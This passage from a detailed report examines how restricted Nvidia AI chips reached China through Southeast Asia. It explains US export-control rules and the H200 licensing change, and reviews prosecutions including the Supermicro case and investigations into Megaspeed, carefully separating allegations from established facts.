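In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Lawyers call this "reason to know". A distributor is in a fairly good position if it asks a new customer about its data centre and gets a plausible answer, but not if it notices that the customer has no data centre and stops asking questions to keep the sale. A seller that ignored several of the warning signs BIS publishes will find it hard to claim it didn't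 know.

The first flight can be unlawful as well as the last if the distributor knows where the server will end up. Under the transit provision that BIS adopted in 2016, a distributor that knows the server will stop in Kuala Lumpur for a week and then fly to Hong Kong needs a licence for China before the server leaves Taiwan.

The current wording leaves some room for argument when a Malaysian company actually buys the goods before reselling them. The older text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also covered goods "intended for reexport" to another country, while the current text mentions only transit. This difference probably doesn't help a seller that knows the goods will be resold to China. The foreign direct product rule depends on knowledge of the destination, and General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has happened or is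 about to happen.

General Prohibition Ten applies even to companies that neither buy nor sell chips, because it also covers storing, transporting, forwarding and financing chips. A freight forwarder breaks it by moving a crate it knows contains unlicensed H100s for a Chinese buyer.

Ignorance of the law is a weaker defence than ignorance of the facts, because BIS can generally impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment without proving that the sender knew a licence was necessary. But criminal prosecutors have to show that the accused acted wilfully, which usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

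It is unclear how many small traders understand the rules. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that only a few specialists could fully follow them, and that smaller firms might not know whether they were complying. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the definition of a controlled chip the following year. It also began requiring US exporters to put the chips' control classification on the commercial invoice, partly so that foreign companies could recognise what they had received. Such an invoice in a trader's files would be useful evidence of what the trader knew. But the requirement applies to US exporters, so a server sold from Taiwan may come without the classification on its invoice.

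### How the rules for the H200 changed

The meaning of "restricted" has also changed since the C4ADS records end. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put President Trump's decision on the H200 into the regulations. Officials now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed because it counts a shortcut that the TPP formula leaves out.) A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000,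 well over the limit, so BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for Blackwell chips.

To get a license, the exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number of chips of that model sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a licensed chip has to pass through the United States before going to China, and the importer pays a 25% tariff when it arrives there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

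The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for an H200 that a company re-exports to China from Malaysia or Vietnam. This makes newer trade records a little easier to interpret. An H200 shipped from the United States to Hong Kong may well have a licence, but one that a Malaysian company sends there almost certainly doesn't, unless it was only in transit through Malaysia from the United States.

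Few H200s reached China at first, partly because of the Chinese government. In July 2026, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, Chinese officials were letting some in under their own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 H200s under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

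Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion included all those chips, they would have cost about $4,000 each, but a server with eight of them sells for around $253,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

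The stockpile also shows that Chinese import officials, unlike BIS, do not count a chip in Hong Kong as having arrived in China.

Something similar happened in 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules. US exports resumed that July, but Chinese regulators raised security concerns and in effect banned purchases. Demand then rose for second-hand A100s and H100s, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. Some of those A100s had been in China since before the controls, but anyone who could bring in more from abroad would also have profited from the extra demand.

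Buying a restricted Nvidia chip is not an offence in China, because the US licence requirement is not part of Chinese law. This helps to explain why universities and state institutes name the chips openly in their procurement contracts. A trader who brought H200s into mainland China from Hong Kong without import approval might have a problem with Chinese customs, but that would be separate from the missing US licence.

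Under US law, a buyer in Shanghai who knows that a chip arrived without a licence can break General Prohibition Ten by using it. US officials are unlikely to be able to arrest that buyer. They can put the buyer's institution on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US goods and technology, but this has little further effect on institutions that are already tightly restricted. The Harbin Institute of Technology and the National University of Defense Technology were already on the list when BIS tightened the restrictions on them in 2022.

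## How did the larger schemes described by US prosecutors use Southeast Asia?

US officials can seldom arrest buyers in China, so they prosecute the people who sell, broker and ship the chips, many of whom live in the United States. These cases produce evidence that customs entries lack, including private messages, bank transfers and buyers' assurances to sellers. In several cases, prosecutors say, servers meant for China from the start were ordered in the name of a Southeast Asian company and routed through the region.

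Much of this is still allegation. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account of why someone should face charges, and an indictment is a formal charge that a grand jury has approved, so neither is proof. A guilty plea is an admission, but only by the person who makes it. By 1 December 2026, five US cases against a total of 14 defendants had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

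### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant.

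The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company working for Company-1 allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that nobody had a licence for this and that the chips involved were H100s, H200s and Blackwell B200s.

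Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This figure is the value of everything it ordered, though press reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The department says at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors clearly believe much more went at other times, since they also allege that the servers Company-1 was supposed to be storing had already left.

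The weeks covered by the $510 million figure ended at about 15 May, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for advanced chips across Southeast Asia. Anyone planning to divert servers had good reason to get them out of the United States before then. The timing is suggestive but proves little by itself, because an honest data-centre company would also have hurried.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed how fast Company-1 was growing. It brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024 and was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). The staff paused shipments for an audit that October, paused them again briefly in April 2025, and ordered another review that August. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.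 *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang is alleged to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during the August review. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's products, set out in a rented warehouse, and that the real ones were already in China. According to the indictment, Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit. A few days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors brought the charges in March.

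The US Commerce Department carried out its own check in December 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras filmed two people preparing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors identify them as Sun and another broker. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

The replicas show a weakness in end-use checks. A convincing dummy can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers, unless the inspector also switches the server on and looks at what is running. A warehouse full of unused servers should also raise questions, because AI hardware is expensive and loses value quickly. Prosecutors describe an attempt to deceive during the December check, but they do not allege that it fooled anyone.

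Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

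Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the accused deceived the company too. In August, Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

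Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point out that a witness awaiting sentence has an interest in helping the prosecution.

### The reports about a Thai firm and Alibaba

In May 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing when the story appeared. Reuters could not immediately verify it (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters, 2026).

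An Alibaba spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company has no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or any broker in the indictment, and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The number on its website was disconnected, and staff at its official address would not let a reporter in.

The evidence is stronger for OBON's role than for Alibaba's. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at about the time of Supermicro's first audit. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and slowed again before the August review. This pattern closely fits the indictment's account of Company-1, although the code also covers other makers' servers. The reported link to Alibaba depends on the unnamed sources. Even proof that Alibaba used advanced Nvidia chips would not confirm this link, because US rules generally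 let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, and Alibaba is known to do so.

If the identification is right, OBON's part in a national AI project may explain why such large orders seemed believable. In May 2024, OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre as the basis for Siam AI, a cloud business that later became Thailand's first official Nvidia Cloud Partner. The project gave OBON a reason to buy servers, though perhaps not billions of dollars' worth.

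Siam AI is a separate company from OBON and denies any involvement in smuggling. Its chief executive, who ran OBON until at least May 2024, told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on his former company. Someone familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON was one of its suppliers, so some of the servers OBON imported may have stayed in Thailand.

### The Florida case

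*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes a smaller case in Florida. In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men over shipments of Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that authorities say never took part in a property transaction. They and a third man, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford. The fourth, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company, which was licensed to sell Nvidia products.

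Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s, enough to fill 50 eight-chip servers, reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators disrupted two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. By comparison, the two Etron shipments from Vietnam held 24 A100s in total.

Janford was a property company, so a careful seller would have asked why it needed hundreds of GPUs. That safeguard doesn't work if the seller is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here.

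The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The charges carry maximum sentences of 20 years for export evasion, 10 years for smuggling and 20 years for each count of money laundering.

### The Hao Global case

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That total includes goods that never reached China. Across the wider investigation, officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

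The first consignment, $10.8 million of Lenovo baseboards, did reach Hong Kong by way of Singapore. It was worth about four-fifths as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS set combined. Hsu had told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, as The Wire China found in the court papers.

For his next order, Hsu gave Lenovo the cover story that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. In January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which would carry 2,400 GPUs and cost $55.6 million. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta that February.

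The group then turned to warehouses around New York, where workers attached the false "SANDKYAN" labels. Investigators say some of these goods went to Canada as "adapters" and probably continued to China from there, so this part of the scheme didn't need Southeast Asia.

Two Chinese companies also paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia), Taiwan and China. US investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to mainland China. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and plans. The Wire China found nothing in the court papers to suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

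Two other men deny the charges against them and face a jury trial in Houston. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of directing the relabelling and Benlin Yuan of organising people to inspect the relabelled chips for the Hong Kong logistics company. BIS agents had quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and the group apparently thought they had been stolen. According to the complaint, someone connected with Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million to get them back, and an associate paid it after the inspection.

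Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. His admissions make this case better supported than the Florida one, but they do not prove the charges against Gong or Yuan.

### Earthmade, ALX and the Thai orders that failed

In the newest US case, which is also one of the largest, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026 on charges that include conspiracy to violate export controls. Lui allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

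*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024 and used Malaysia and Singapore as the third countries. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had received the servers.

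Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. This is unusual because a shipping company normally charges customers to move goods and doesn't pay for the goods. The two firms may also have traded in servers, or may have passed on someone else's money. The indictment includes a money-laundering charge, which suggests prosecutors see the payments as part of the scheme.

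According to the US Department of Justice, export records linked ALX Solutions, another US company, to at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. One of the investigators' clearest clues was that none of the supposed recipients had paid for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million in January 2024. Two Chinese nationals, Yang and Geng, face a complaint in the case. Prosecutors also note that ALX was founded shortly after the United States began requiring licences for the chips.

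In March 2026, prosecutors also accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers for China in the names of companies in Thailand. The complaint dates the conspiracy from May 2023, according to The Daily Signal. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

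Prosecutors need to prove intent, and the messages in that case, if genuine, would make it difficult for Zheng to argue that he did not know the rules. In March 2024, Kelly allegedly drafted a business pitch that openly mentioned buyers in China. Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", saying that it could attract the US government's attention. When Gerut described the exchange in May 2026, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

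### What the cases have in common

The table lists the main allegations and admissions. The values are not directly comparable because some cover everything a company bought and others include failed orders.

| Case | Route | Scale | Intermediaries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | $2.5 billion in purchases; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Company-1, brokers, a logistics company | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
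| Florida | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | 400 A100s allegedly delivered; two more shipments disrupted | Janford Realtor and an Alabama supplier | Four men charged |
| Hao Global | US, Singapore, Hong Kong for the first consignment; others through Canada | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hao Global, Fortune Global, payment intermediaries | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
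| Earthmade | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | More than $300 million alleged | Earthmade and two Malaysian shipping companies | Lui charged |
| ALX Solutions | US, Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly on to China | At least 21 shipments | Freight forwarders and shipping companies | Two people charged by complaint |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | US, Thailand, China (planned) | 1,250 servers ordered; both orders failed | Thai companies named as buyers | Three people charged by complaint |

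Nearly all the schemes depended on a buyer that a seller could accept. Company-1 had warehouses and apparently leases, Earthmade was an established computer reseller, and Hao Global and Janford were at least American companies.

The schemes also relied on false statements about the end user. For most of this period, sales to genuine customers in Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so a seller who believed the statement had no reason to apply for one. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when the goods left. In practice, the seller's compliance staff had to spot the lie. They stopped the two Thai orders, but at Supermicro they had to contend with a co-founder of their own company.

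The schemes also disguised the goods. The Supermicro case involved unmarked boxes, and the Houston case involved invented brand names or vague customs descriptions. ALX's December 2024 shipment also carried a false label. Prosecutors in Taiwan describe similar deception in a case they brought in August 2026, in which 74 of 130 servers with Blackwell B300 chips allegedly entered China. That case involved forged documents, fake inspections and transfers through Japan and Indonesia, according to the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026).

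The money came from China in at least two of the US cases, Hao Global and ALX. In the Earthmade case, published information traces it only as far back as Malaysia. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors describe orders arranged for customers in China and payments through New York banks, but the Justice Department's summary doesn't identify who gave Company-1 its $2.5 billion. Chinese customers are the most likely source, since a Southeast Asian company would have little reason to buy thousands of servers and give them away.

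### How they differ from the shipments in customs data

The schemes prosecutors describe are much larger than the trade C4ADS found. Company-1's purchases were worth nearly 190 times as much as the 50 C4ADS shipments combined, and the $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks was 38 times as much. The 27 servers that Earthmade allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur cost about $281,000 each, close to the $268,000 average for a whole shipment in the C4ADS set. One ordinary order in a criminal case could therefore contain as much hardware as half of the C4ADS shipments.

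The people in these cases allegedly tried to keep Nvidia's name off the boxes or the papers, so a count of explicitly named chips, like C4ADS's, would be most likely to miss the large, organised shipments. If Company-1 is OBON, the biggest alleged scheme ran through Thailand, which is not among the three transit countries in the C4ADS records.

The defendants in the US cases had to deceive American sellers and avoid American inspectors, which took much more planning than openly declaring an A100 on a flight from Vietnam to Hong Kong. A trader who does that doesn't need to name a false end user, because the papers already show the sale to Hong Kong.

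The cases are also a selective sample, because US investigators can most easily search warehouses, obtain bank records and arrest people in the United States, and so are more likely to uncover schemes that begin there. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that the Houston scheme ran directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. A server that a Taiwanese company builds and sells to a Malaysian trader may never pass through an American warehouse. If the trader sends it on to Hong Kong, a Malaysian customs entry could be the only public trace.

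## Was Megaspeed a data-centre operator or a channel to China?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company formed in 2023, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within about two years. It says it rents out computing power from data centres in the region, while US investigators suspect it of sending chips on to China. Both could be true, because a firm with real data centres could still divert some of its chips. There is good evidence that Alibaba was a very large customer of Megaspeed. The evidence that Megaspeed itself shipped chips to China is much weaker, and no charges against the company were public in early December 2026.

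C4ADS credits the figure of $4.6 billion in imports to Bloomberg and The New York Times. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Thai summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data up to November 2025 and covers about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. That is roughly $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for chips in complete servers.

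These are all imports. Nobody has published outgoing entries for Megaspeed like those in the C4ADS set of 50 shipments.

### From 7Road to a Singaporean owner

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath, 7Road sold it about five months after the first US chip controls to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company. Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, controlled Huang Le, which carries her Chinese name. In November 2023, Huang Le sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean citizen. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

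BIS's licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers took effect in the same month. If 7Road had still owned Megaspeed, the rule would have covered every restricted server Megaspeed bought. The timing doesn't prove that anyone arranged the sales to avoid the rule. Even if someone did, a company may lawfully change owners to escape a licence requirement, as long as the change is real.

There are some reasons to doubt that Huang fully handed Megaspeed over to Tan when she sold it. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at the time of the police investigation, which began more than a year after the sale. The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role.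 Neither finding shows that she still owned the company, since she could have controlled it without owning it.

The location of Megaspeed's headquarters is also open to question. Relying on a New York Times investigation, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote in a letter that the company's executives were mostly based in China. He named the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai and apparently the same man as Tan Yong Pong. If the managers ran the business from Shanghai, BIS could argue that Megaspeed's headquarters were there, whoever held the shares.

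Descriptions of the Chinese state's involvement vary. Cotton called 7Road "government-owned". Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records that connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complex web of companies. Such past investment is a much weaker link to the state than present control.

C4ADS is more cautious still, writing only that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. A tie could mean anything from a home address in Shanghai to a controlling stake, and whether the licence rule applies depends on which it is. Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. The share register may indeed list no Chinese shareholders, but that would not settle C4ADS's question of whether someone other than the registered owner ultimately owns the company.

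### What Alibaba was paying for

A company in China can rent the use of a chip that stays in Malaysia. Its engineers send data and instructions over the internet, and the server does the calculations and sends back the results. Such rentals were largely lawful in the years in question, unlike shipments to China or sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary, though the November 2026 rule now restricts some of them.

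Megaspeed's main customer seems to have been a tenant of this kind. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a massive build-out across Malaysia with Alibaba as the primary customer. The reviewers could not get access to any of Megaspeed's cloud services to test them. That would be expected if Megaspeed had rented all its machines to one client, but also if the machines had gone elsewhere.

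Much better evidence came out on 1 December 2026, when Reuters described 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. The entries total about $13.3 billion, a figure that includes loans, deposits and overlapping deals, so it can't be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of imports. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Several of the largest hardware orders went to Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

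The table compares some of these entries. The unit costs come from dividing each amount by the number of units.

| Entry | Amount | Units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from Aivres: H100 servers | $578 million | 2,362 | $245,000 |
| Order from Aivres: H200 servers | $547 million | 2,248 | $243,000 |
| Order from Aivres: GB300 Blackwell "modules" | $804 million | 249 | $3.23 million |
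| Apex agreement: computing modules | $445 million | 2,248 | $198,000 |
| Apex deposit: computing modules | $2.12 billion | 615 | $3.45 million |
| Apex deposit: Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion | 440 | $3.45 million |

At more than $3 million each, the GB300 "modules" are probably complete racks of 72 chips. The 2,248 H200 servers exactly match the number of modules in one of Apex's agreements, so Megaspeed may have bought them for that contract. Apex's deposits also come close to the price of the racks. If Apex, as the customer, put up the money, that would explain how Megaspeed could order billions of dollars' worth of hardware when it held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023.

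On this evidence, Megaspeed looks like a data-centre operator, but not necessarily a lawful one. If Apex paid for the machines and could use all of them, US officials could argue that Apex was the real buyer and Megaspeed only held them for it. Megaspeed could then have needed a licence even if it kept every chip in Malaysia. However, the deposits were refundable and were part of a computing-service agreement that ran until March 2028, terms that might also fit a long rental.

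Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. Alibaba says Apex has never broken US export rules, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). Nvidia's answer, reported in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026), concerns its own conduct and doesn't establish what a customer did with its chips.

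### Signs of diversion

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed to hold, based on trade documents, company data and interviews in several countries. It found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* gives the same gap between imports and declared capacity as the reason for US officials' interest.

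The gap could have an innocent cause. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. The Reuters records include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts in Malaysia and an August 2025 proposal for another 100 megawatts during 2026. Megaspeed was apparently still looking for space long after it began importing chips, so many may have been in storage. Reporters may also have missed some buildings.

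Storage could also explain why, according to Cotton, US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. This looks suspicious because boxed chips are easy to move, and a company that pays $245,000 for a server normally wants to rent it out as soon as possible. But these chips were still in Malaysia. Missing chips would be evidence of diversion, and Cotton's letter doesn't mention any.

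Cotton also described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, whose few employees rarely saw the executives. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* covered the offices again in November 2026. Renting computing power to one big client takes few office workers, so the near-empty offices are better evidence of who really managed the company than of where the chips went.

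According to Cotton, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling in the summer of 2025, which suggested that the crackdown had scared the company off. The US government later disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, which explains the halt in orders at least as well.

The most direct evidence comes from Shanghai. In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents that placed Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre connected with Alice Huang. One firm there, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan of about $14 million (Stan, 2026). A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story (Сизов, 2026).

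Shuoyao is unlikely to have invented the rack to impress a bank, because the papers included its serial number, and Bloomberg traced it to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. The trace to Gigabyte also complicates the link to Megaspeed, whose only large GB300 order in the published records went to Aivres. Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The New York Times earlier found nearly 400 servers at three Chinese firms tied to Huang. If each held eight chips, the total would be about 3,200, or 2.4% of the number Megaspeed imported. The servers would show that restricted hardware reached her business circle in China, but investigators would need matching serial numbers or shipping papers to connect them with Megaspeed's imports.

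### The checks that found nothing

Nvidia told Bloomberg in 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times, accounted for all the chips, and found no sign of diversion. If Nvidia did count all 136,000, that would answer most of the suspicions. But it may have counted only the chips it knew Megaspeed had, and Megaspeed also bought through other companies. Nvidia was also not a neutral inspector, since it had earned a great deal from these sales. The replica servers in the Supermicro case show how a visitor might be fooled, although nobody has alleged that Megaspeed used any.

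Nvidia was also defending Megaspeed in public six months after it stopped selling to the company. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a supplier can cut off a customer over government suspicions without having found anything itself. But readers of Nvidia's statement would not have guessed that Megaspeed was already on the list.

The Malaysian government told Bloomberg only that it was continuously monitoring compliance, and declined to describe any investigation. That statement does not clear Megaspeed of wrongdoing.

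Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US authorities and hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). An inventory with serial numbers, checked against the sellers' invoices, could settle much of the argument if outsiders were allowed to verify it. That won't be simple, because some machines may have moved since Nvidia's inspectors saw them. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that the data-centre arm of the investment firm Bain Capital had removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

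### The investigations in 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia made its "no sell" decision in June. These dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The departments did not say whether the decision also covered sales through other companies. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded its $804 million GB300 order with Aivres.

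Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025. Its police and customs officers suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else.

On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, this was how it first learned of the US interest in her and the company. Singaporean police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. Neither government has published what the check found. Because the servers had gone on to Malaysia, agents visiting Singapore could have learned more about the paperwork than about the hardware.

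Singapore then needed evidence from abroad. Its police asked for information about Supermicro, a supplier relevant to the case, but the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked US officials for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and says it has received little.

In February 2026 the police decided they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, let her leave and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The decision on Huang does not settle the company's position or explain what happened to the servers.

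US officials also suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the suspicion were correct, it would not show where any chips went. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

### Nvidia's email to the investigators

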